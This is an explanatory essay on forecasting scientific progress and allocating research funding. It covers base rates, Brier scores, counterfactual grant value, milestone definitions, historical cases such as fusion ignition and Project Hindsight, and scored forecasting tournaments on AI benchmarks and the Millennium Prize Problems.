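# Forecasting Scientific Progress and Allocating Research Effort Under Uncertainty

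## What does it mean to forecast a research programme?

A research programme is sustained work by one or more groups towards a shared goal, using a shared approach. Governments, charities, companies and researchers have to decide which programmes to start, continue or drop without knowing how the work will turn out. Each of these decisions rests on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A charity that pays for a ten-year search for a vaccine has in effect judged that the chance of getting one is worth the money.

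Some research is much easier to forecast than the rest. *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries*, a 2017 CU Boulder article on work by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and two co-authors, describes a range of predictability. Physicists had reason to expect the Higgs boson, a particle, years before they found it, while penicillin was discovered after very little preceding research. Most programmes proposed for funding fall between these extremes, and for them the question "will it work?" is too imprecise to be much use.

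### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a programme will work may be asking any of these:

1. Is the result possible at all?
2. Will anyone reach it, and by when?
3. Will this programme reach it?
4. What difference would extra effort make?

The Human Genome Project, an example from the economists Franzoni and Stephan's *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (2021), shows that researchers can be sure of reaching a goal without knowing when. When the project began in 1990, existing techniques were already good enough to guarantee that somebody would eventually read the three billion "letters" of human DNA, but it was unclear whether fifteen years would be enough. Researchers had a working draft within ten years.

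The giant laser at the National Ignition Facility in California was designed to make a capsule of hydrogen fuel release more energy by nuclear fusion than it takes to set the reaction off, but it was uncertain whether it could ever do so. Supporters all but promised success when the laser began operating in 2009. It missed its 2012 deadline, and in 2016 a US Department of Energy review said that the question was now "if", and no longer "when", the machine would reach its goal "in its current configuration". Stephen Bodner, a fusion physicist who had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would spoil the attempt, took the review as confirmation, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). The facility reached its goal on 5 December 2022, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). By then its staff had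 raised the laser's energy, changed how they fired it and improved the fuel capsules, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service. So the 2016 configuration may well have been incapable of reaching the goal, even though the facility eventually did.

Franzoni and Stephan call the two kinds of doubt natural uncertainty, which is about whether the thing is there to find, and methodological uncertainty, which is about whether the proposed approach can find it. Their main example is IceCube, a detector buried in the ice at the South Pole to catch neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Violent events outside the solar system had to produce enough neutrinos to detect, and the method had to work in ice that nobody knew much about. The first proposal assumed that the ice would be clear of bubbles at a depth of about 500 metres, which was 1,000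 metres too shallow.

Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, write the split as a product:

P(success) = P(nature allows it) × P(this approach works, if nature allows it)

If the first factor is 60% and the second is 30%, the programme has an 18% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the result is possible drops only from 60% to about 51%, so somebody else may still be able to achieve it.

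### Two laboratories and one grant

Suppose, as an invented example, that a foundation wants a cheap blood test for a cancer that doctors now find too late. It can make one grant of $20 million. Laboratory A is large, well funded and the favourite in the field. Laboratory B is small, has an unusual idea and can barely pay for it. The foundation's advisers come back with these estimates:

| Question | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
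|---|---|---|
| Is such a test possible? | 90% | 90% |
| Will anyone have one within ten years, without the grant? | 70% | 70% |
| Will this laboratory have one within ten years, with the grant? | 50% | 15% |
| How much does the grant add to the chance that anyone has one? | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |

A is far more likely to succeed than B, but funding A changes almost nothing because A would continue without the grant. Funding B might raise B's chance of success from 3% to 15%. In many of the cases where B succeeds, however, somebody else would have succeeded anyway, so the grant raises the chance that anyone succeeds by only about four percentage points.

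To turn this into a decision, the foundation needs the expected value of each grant. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If the test would be worth $1 billion to patients, A's work has an expected value of $500 million and B's has $150 million. What matters for the grant is its counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. That is $10 million for A and $40 million for B. At a price of $20 million, the foundation should turn down the favourite and fund the outsider. (The table leaves out speed. If money for A brought the test forward by two years, those two years of benefit would belong in A's column.)

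Wu and Dworkin call this difference the "but for" effect of funding. They point out that once a funder has made its choice, only one of the two forecasts, with the grant or without it, can be checked against what happens. Forecasters can therefore build a track record on whether funded projects succeed, but almost none on what the funding changed. In their own trial, Wu and Dworkin removed this problem by assuming that nobody else would do the work. That was defensible because neither universities nor companies had much reason to take on the projects they were considering. In a crowded field, the same assumption would make every grant look better than it is.

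Anyone who uses Wu and Dworkin's method should also check the algebra. When a project has two separate outcomes whose values add, its expected value is u₁P₁ + u₂P₂, where u is the value of an outcome and P its probability. The simplified formula they print also subtracts (u₁ + u₂) times the probability of achieving both, which gives an expected value of zero for a project certain to achieve both.

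### Where the probabilities come from

When a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance, she means that about one in five of the things she gives 20% should happen. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year, he asked the members to write down how long the rest would take, and their guesses centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He knew this base rate but had not thought to use it, and his own guess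 had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the chance that a drug candidate goes from pre-human testing to approval at 8.5% overall, 4.1% for cancer drugs and 17.8% for drugs against blood disorders. A new treatment for leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, could belong to either of the last two classes. Their rates differ by a factor of about four, and a forecaster cannot calculate which class is the right one. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but usually contains fewer past cases, and a new kind of programme may have no close class.

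### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but it is easy to achieve without being informative. If half the events in a set happen, someone who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

Forecasters therefore use a score that also gives credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted one that would give weather forecasters no reason to play the system. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast then scores

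(0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens, and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

Lower is better, and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her forecasts. (Brier himself added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

The square is there for a reason. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q. The score she should expect is

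p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so she expects her best score when she announces what she believes. The other term, p(1 − p), is what she would score if she knew only the base rate. It equals 0.25 when half the events happen and about 0.08 when 8.5% of them do. A score of 0.08 would show no skill on a list of typical new drug candidates, but a great deal of skill on questions that usually split evenly. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable without that baseline.

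Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has published such a record for its own staff. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they averaged a Brier score of 0.217 on 743 forecasts about grants. About half of the events happened, so the baseline was 0.25 and the staff beat it modestly. Their calibration was good except at the top, where events given a probability above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such forecasts. The staff also chose what to predict and mostly marked their own predictions, so the score may slightly overstate their accuracy.

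If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, we learn very little about her, because such events should happen one time in five. Suppose a rival gave the same event 60%. That is three times her probability, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival, but only by three to one. Even ten forecasts are weak evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 20% on ten independent questions, there is still about a 12% chance that four or more of the events happen, which would make her probabilities look at most half what they should be. With a hundred such questions, there is almost no chance that forty or more of the events happen.

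The questions have to be independent. Ten milestones that all depend on the same new microscope are closer to one forecast than to ten. Research questions also take a long time to resolve. About half of the 2,850 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had logged by March 2022 were not yet due. A forecast that is right by luck can mislead as easily as one that is wrong by luck. In Kahneman's own case, the forecast based on past teams was accurate, but he calls that a fluke and argues for base rates on general grounds instead.

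### Why a forecast needs a milestone

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on whether the event happened. A milestone is a result defined precisely enough in advance for them to agree.

Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the fusion laser, list more than one definition of "ignition". One requires the fuel to heat itself faster than it loses heat. Another, which a National Academy of Sciences committee used in 1997 and the Department of Energy adopted, requires the fusion energy to exceed the laser energy that went in. A shot in August 2021 produced 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light. It met the self-heating definition but not the Academy's. The December 2022 shot passed the Academy's threshold, as Herrmann (2023) reported to the Academy in *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*. Anyone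 who had given "ignition by the end of 2021" a 20% chance would have scored 0.64 under the self-heating definition and 0.04 under the Academy's.

Vague wording causes further problems when funding depends on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) describes a trial of Wu and Dworkin's method, in which reviewers completed 19 forecast-based reviews of five life-science proposals with two milestones each. A few reviewers complained that a team could technically meet some of the milestones while missing their point. Meeting a milestone only technically is more likely but less valuable than meeting it as intended, and the reviewers did not know which to forecast. One of them suggested breaking a vague milestone into steps that an outsider could check.

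A milestone can be precise enough to check but may not represent much scientific progress. One proposal concerned *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists often study. Its second milestone was a model that could predict, with a stated level of statistical fit, how every neuron responds when an experimenter stimulates one of them. Anyone could check whether the model met that standard, but one reviewer doubted that meeting it "would greatly improve our understanding of the brain".

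Any programme whose real aim is understanding has this difficulty. The funder can forecast a measurable proxy, but then it risks paying for a good number without the insight that number was meant to indicate. Or it can ask experts to judge the work years later, as the trial planned to do for the impact of each milestone, but then the reviewers are forecasting a panel's opinion. Either way, the funder doesn't get a probability that the programme will produce understanding. It also has no clear way to notice failure, because a programme can't be late if nobody has defined what would count as understanding.

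### Starting and continuing

Deciding whether to start a programme and deciding whether to continue it require different forecasts. At the start, the funder weighs the full cost against the chance of success. Later, the funder should weigh only the remaining cost against the chance of success from that point, because the money already spent can't be recovered.

That chance can change a great deal along the way. The stage-by-stage rates that Sertkaya and colleagues used imply that a drug candidate with an 8.5% chance before human testing has about 12.5% when human trials begin, and about 58% when it enters phase 3, the large trials that come last. The 12.5% figure fits a wider survey of the literature, *Need for NAMs*, in which Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 80 to 91% of candidates entering human trials have failed since the 1960s. Several of the researchers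 behind that survey belong to groups that oppose animal testing, but their figures agree with Sertkaya's on this point. The high failure rate among all candidates is therefore not a reason to stop a drug that has reached phase 3.

In other programmes the outlook worsens over time. Years without a result may mean that the problem is harder than anyone thought. Being able to stop at that point is a reason to start some long shots. Economists call the worth of this ability option value, and people who never stop get none of it. Kahneman's team heard that it faced perhaps six more years of work and a 40% chance of failure, talked for a few minutes and carried on. "We should have quit that day," he writes. By the time the book was ready, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

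Continuing a research programme can also be risky. Franzoni and Stephan describe James Allison, an immunologist who kept working on an antibody that frees the immune system to attack tumours. Other treatments of this general kind had disappointed or proved dangerous, and drug companies had lost interest. Regulators approved his drug in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. This is a single case, and people tell it because it ended well. Many failed attempts are never published, as Franzoni and Stephan note, so we don't know how many researchers persisted on similar evidence and failed.

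## Can discoveries be foreseen at all?

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 20% chance assumes that people can know something useful about a discovery before anyone makes it. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that people can't, or that planning research around such forecasts does harm.

### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper offered what he thought was a proof that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking theories that claim to do so, above all Marxism. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods. The second premise is the one that matters for research. *Popper and the Course of History*, from Mises Wire, explains that if we could predict what people will know in the future, we would already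 know it, so it would not be future knowledge. Popper found this premise "convincing in itself", as quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*

He was right about one kind of prediction. To predict the theory of relativity in 1900, in full and with good reasons to believe it, someone would have had to work the theory out, so the prediction would itself have been the discovery.

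Mises Wire discusses two replies. The first is that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea how to build a set. The second, which its writer prefers, is that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. Similarly, a teacher who tells his class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to is right, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

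The television reply is the more useful one for funders because it describes the sort of forecast they need. People can often define a milestone long before they know how to reach it. Fermat's Last Theorem went without a proof for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s. At any time before then, two mathematicians could have bet on whether a proof would appear by a given date without knowing the proof themselves.

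Popper's argument does cause trouble where nobody can even describe the result. No one could have given odds on X-rays in 1890, because no one had the idea of them. How much of science is like that is a question of fact, which logic can't answer. (Mises Wire's writer expects plenty of surprises too. He denies only that Popper proved it.)

### Experts who were wrong shortly before success

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper. By his own later account, it annoyed him, and he thought of a way to release that power. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, the reactions would multiply. He applied for a patent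 in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and four years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear chain reaction.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, builds a general argument on cases like this. He was replying to people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that human-level AI was near before working on its safety. He adds two examples in which the forecasters themselves later succeeded. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi put the odds against a chain reaction in uranium at 90%.

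Yudkowsky offers several explanations. "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. The date of a discovery also depends on what the best-informed group knows, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described his own failure of this kind. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Thousands of people were by then building the atomic bomb, which Polanyi later counted as the answer they had missed.

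Forecasters also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. After asking around, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. Rutherford's mistake looks similar. He was talking about firing particles at atoms in the laboratory, which was a hopeless way to produce power. (Yudkowsky says Rutherford dismissed energy from fission, but nobody had discovered fission yet.) The year before, a researcher in Rutherford's own laboratory had discovered the neutron, which made Szilard's idea possible.

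People repeat these stories because the experts were wrong. An engineer who said in 1850 that powered flight was fifty years away would have been nearly right, and the forecast would probably have been forgotten. To learn how often experts fail in this way, we would need a list of all such forecasts, including the unremarkable ones.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty rolls, and after any number of failures should still expect to need twenty more. That expectation is sound even when the next roll turns out to be a 1. Now suppose that a hundred inventions each have a one-in-twenty chance of arriving in any year, and that an expert on each one correctly expects a twenty-year wait. About ten of the inventions will still arrive within two years. Anecdotes about those ten would make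 their experts look like bad forecasters, though all hundred experts had given the best possible forecast.

Fermi's forecast was fairly reasonable, since he gave success a 10% chance, and some events do happen after a well-calibrated forecaster gives them a 10% chance. Wright was wrong if he meant that nobody could fly before 1951, but if "fifty years" was his average guess, with wide uncertainty, then his forecast was unlucky when success came two years later. He made the remark after a disappointing season of glider trials. His pessimism did no harm because he went back to work, but it might have if he had been asking others for funding.

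The die example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. He grants that people who called flight "decades away" were right when it was decades away, but he objects that they said the same thing when it was close, so the statement is very weak evidence. If experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when a discovery is decades off and 80% of the time when it is two years off, hearing it should multiply the odds that the discovery is decades off, rather than two years off, by only 9/8. If the second figure is 30%, it should multiply them by three. The anecdotes show that the second figure is above zero, but not whether it is 30% or 80%.

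Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers present agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concludes that the panel had no model of progress to support its long-range confidence. A survey he cites supports this. In 2016, researchers asked when all occupations would have an even chance of being automatable said in 121 years, while others asked a similar question about "every task" said in 44. One commenter, whose description of the survey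 another commenter confirmed, attributed part of the gap to the first group having just estimated when several individual jobs would be automatable.

His conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. He thinks people can rarely predict the timing of a discovery with confidence more than a year or two ahead, especially if they are outside the leading project. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was far off, because he could see how to do it. A funder who reads a laboratory's progress reports is better placed to judge than someone who reads the newspapers, and may only need to know whether the laboratory has a decent chance of succeeding within ten years.

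### When aiming at the goal leads away from it

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman raise a different objection in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that an ambitious goal is a bad guide even for people who want to reach it, because the steps that lead there usually don't look like the goal. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, and the tubes later made electronic computers possible. A nineteenth-century funder who supported only work that resembled a computer would not have paid for them.

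Their evidence comes partly from an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze. A program generated controllers for the robot, kept the better ones, changed them slightly at random and repeated the process. In one version, "better" meant finishing closer to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the program ignored the exit and kept controllers that finished where earlier ones had not. The harder maze had dead ends that were close to the exit in a straight line, so a robot trying to get nearer would drive into one and stay there. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when the program selected for closeness to the exit and 4 when it selected at random.

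This result depends on the maze. In an easier one, both methods worked, although aiming at the exit took about three times as many attempts. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the hard maze, novelty search nearly always failed as well, because robots could keep reaching new places forever by wandering into the empty space outside. Science also has many directions that are new but lead nowhere useful.

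One could also blame the measure rather than the goal, since a program that scored robots by walking distance instead of straight-line distance would have led them out. Stanley and Lehman reply that nobody has a map of undiscovered science, so researchers have to use something like the straight line. I think that is right for distant goals, and they accept that objectives work for modest ones, a step or so beyond what people can already do, such as the Human Genome Project. But a programme's backers may not know which kind of goal they have, and the experiment gives them no way to tell except by noticing that progress on the chosen measure has stopped.

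Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) argues against directing science from the centre. It compares scientists to a group of people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. The fastest way, he argued, is to let them work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever somebody fits a piece. If one person directed them all, the others would have to wait for orders, and the group would be hardly faster than its leader working alone. He wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", because he thought its steps were essentially unpredictable and their practical benefits even more so.

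The wartime atomic bomb project is an awkward case for Polanyi, since a government directed it and it worked. However, physicists already knew about fission and had a good idea of what they needed to build by the time the project received large-scale funding. His argument is much stronger for work at an earlier stage. It also relies on forecasts more than it first appears to, because scientists in his republic decide which problems are worth their time and judge the work of people in neighbouring fields. He wanted money to follow those judgements, but he rejected the idea that one office could make them all.

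### Discoveries that people saw coming

Some discoveries arrived much as people had expected. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with a collider they had built largely for the purpose. They had unusually good reason to expect a discovery, because without the Higgs or something else with the same effect, the existing theory gave impossible answers at energies the collider could reach.

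Clauset (2021), in *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery*, shows a chart he made with Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra that arranges 17 famous discoveries from unexpected to expected. CRISPR gene editing and the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, are towards the unexpected end. The structure of DNA, the human genome sequence and gravitational waves are towards the expected end. Clauset describes expected discoveries as ones that follow from accumulated theory and evidence and fit with other ideas. He describes unexpected discoveries as ones that change how people understand the world or turn out to be useful somewhere else.

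The chart is an illustration, and the positions are the authors' judgement. Like the stories about mistaken experts, it is selective, but in the opposite direction, because all 17 discoveries happened and expected discoveries that never came are left out. For example, many physicists expected the collider that found the Higgs to find a family of "supersymmetric" particles too, but more than a decade of searching turned up none. The chart therefore can't be used to judge how far to trust an expectation.

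Whether a discovery is unexpected also depends on whose expectations we consider. The two radio astronomers who found the microwave background in the 1960s were trying to get rid of a hiss in their antenna. But theorists had predicted such radiation in 1948, and a nearby group at Princeton was building an instrument to look for it.

Researchers can overlook a discovery's importance even after it is published. CU Boulder gives the example of a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, which other researchers cited only modestly for decades before it became one of the most important in the field. Clauset and his co-authors call such papers "sleeping beauties". They take them as a sign that a discovery's importance may be partly unpredictable in principle, because it depends on later developments in other fields. They also worry about data that seem to predict success. If funders keep rewarding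 the people and subjects that succeeded before, those people will keep doing well partly because they have the money, and the forecast will look more accurate than it is. They recommend supporting a variety of scientists and approaches, and spending less effort on picking individual discoveries.

### Can an informed outsider judge?

Even if some discoveries can be foreseen, perhaps only the people doing the work can foresee them. Two contributors to an online forum argued about this in terms useful to a funder.

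One of them thought that outsiders can predict only in broad terms, for example that progress will come from able young people at good universities, in fields where experiments give quick answers. He thought that judging whether a particular approach will work requires inside knowledge, much of which is hard to put into words. The other guessed that in modern physics, chemistry and medicine more than 70% of discoveries come from people who were looking for them. He said that other experts can understand why an approach might work without needing a huge amount of time, and so can good forecasters who listen to those experts. He put the researcher's own advantage at less than one "bit", unless she has private information such as the result of a crucial experiment. He added that this was his weakest belief and that anecdotes might change his mind.

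One bit here means a factor of two in the odds. If well-informed outsiders give an approach a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, a researcher with a one-bit advantage could move the odds to one to two, or 33%. That is useful, but a funder could do without it. The first contributor replied that the most successful researchers have many bits, and that one can recognise them because they can explain in detail why the rival approaches will fail. Three bits would raise the same 20% to 67%, and a funder who ignored the researcher would make serious mistakes.

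Neither contributor had data. Funders should still remember the second contributor's point that researchers who fail may be almost as confident as those who succeed. The inside knowledge we hear about belongs to those who succeeded. A fair test would be to have researchers and outsiders give probabilities for the same projects beforehand, then score both groups.

### Two attempts to trace innovations back to their source

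In the 1960s two parts of the US government gathered evidence on whether useful technology comes from research aimed at a need or from research done out of curiosity, and they reached opposite answers. If it comes mostly from research aimed at a need, then people can foresee a good deal, at least about where to look.

The first study came from the Defense Department. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers searched 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft, for knowledge that each system's predecessor had not used. They traced every such advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a fuller search would find.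 The project's leaders reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation funded TRACES in reply. Its researchers studied five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. They followed the research behind them as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70% of the events as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

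The time window accounts for a good part of the difference. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, which meant looking back about 20 years. According to its final report, directed basic research led to a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected work took 20 or more. A search that stops at 20 years will miss much of this slower work. In TRACES, non-mission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 70% of it was over by the 20-year mark. Some 70 of every 100 TRACES events were non-mission research, so only about 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. Mission-oriented work came later, with about 62% inside the window. If the other 30 events followed that pattern, about 19 would remain. Looking back only 20 years would therefore cut the non-mission share from 70% to roughly half.

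Half is still far from 0.3%, so other choices must have mattered too. Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier one that did the same job and left out the science they had in common, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. TRACES picked things that were new, for which more of the science would be recent. The two studies also drew the line between kinds of research in different places, and TRACES gave its teams more freedom in drawing it. Critics complained that Hindsight counted the invention of the transistor as an event like any other. Each agency got the answer that suited its budget. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit a serious analysis, but both studies are open to criticism.

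Some of Hindsight's findings about foresight don't depend on this quarrel. When engineers designed the older systems, only about 10% of the innovations that would improve on them existed. An engineer could reasonably have forecast a better missile but not listed the innovations it would use. Even at the start of a project, the list was incomplete. For three of the systems, planners began development after mistaken assurances that the necessary science and technology were in hand. For one of the three, the Lance missile, about 41% of the events came after development had started.

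The project also looked at some important scientific contributions from people who were not recognised experts. Typically the researcher's peers knew about the work and disagreed sharply about whether the approach had merit, and the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took this as a reason to keep several sources of funding for every field. That seems sensible, and the pattern is some evidence against the idea that informed peers can judge an approach almost as well as the person pursuing it. But the teams started from research that had ended up in a weapon, so they would have missed researchers whose peers were right to doubt them.

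Any study that works backwards from successes has this limitation. It can measure what share of successes came from directed research, but not what share of directed research succeeds, which is what a funder wants to know. Such studies also take a lot of labour and depend on experts to pick out the important events, as *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* points out, and different experts choose different events. A later tracing study, by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, found that 40% of the articles essential to later clinical advances had not been clinically oriented. When other researchers repeated the study with a revised method, they classed between 2% and 21% of the research as basic, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of animal experiments.

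Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues tracked what became of 101 papers published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each said its findings held clear promise for treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the findings in at least one published randomised trial. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using one of those widely.

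## How accurate have forecasts of scientific milestones been?

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues counted how many promising findings became treatments, but the scientists behind those findings had never estimated the probability that they would. Few people have collected and scored forecasts about science in any significant number. One of the better recent records comes from a study of the chance of a global catastrophe.

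### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included superforecasters, who were chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants gave probabilities for 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds, mostly without success. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts for those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

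The biggest surprises were about AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened:

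| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of about 0.84 and the other group's 2.3% gives about 0.95, so both groups did nearly as badly as possible. The experts still gave the event almost four times the probability, which counts in their favour on questions like this one. But the four questions were far from independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve. The participants answered in the last months before ChatGPT came out.

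Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster who always predicts no change will score well despite missing every breakthrough.

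Taking the median forecast on each question improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average about 0.12, while the median forecast of 10% scores 0.01. Taking the median helps when people are wrong in different directions, but most of them underestimated or overestimated the Olympiad result in the same way, so no method of averaging would have produced a good forecast. Even the medians did not beat the rule that simply continued the trend.

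Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast made a year ahead was about right for most of the benchmarks related to AI research. The tournament's participants had to forecast almost three years ahead.

### One forecast, step by step

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, so the other six were a natural test for people who study forecasts of AI.

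*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a standing group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the organisers asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's own report, 277 experts replied, and their median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. The 58 superforecasters who replied gave much the same numbers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the most confident tenth said 95% or more and the least confident tenth said 10% or less.

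The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. One pessimistic expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, while a prize problem can take a whole career.

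In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 2%, almost regardless of what he thought about AI. His reason was the panel's definition of "solved", which required the Clay Institute to have recognized the solution. The institute's rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would therefore have to be in print by the end of 2025, and the institute would have to approve it almost as soon as the two years were up. Recognition of the Poincaré proof took seven years.

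Next came the reference class. His interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, since the prize was 25 years old and one problem had fallen. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations go back to 1822, and he reckoned that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average. The difference matters. At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years is about 18%, and within fifteen years about 45%. At one per century, the figures are about 5% and 14%. (Both rates also suffer from the way the list came about, because Clay only chose problems that everybody had failed to solve.)

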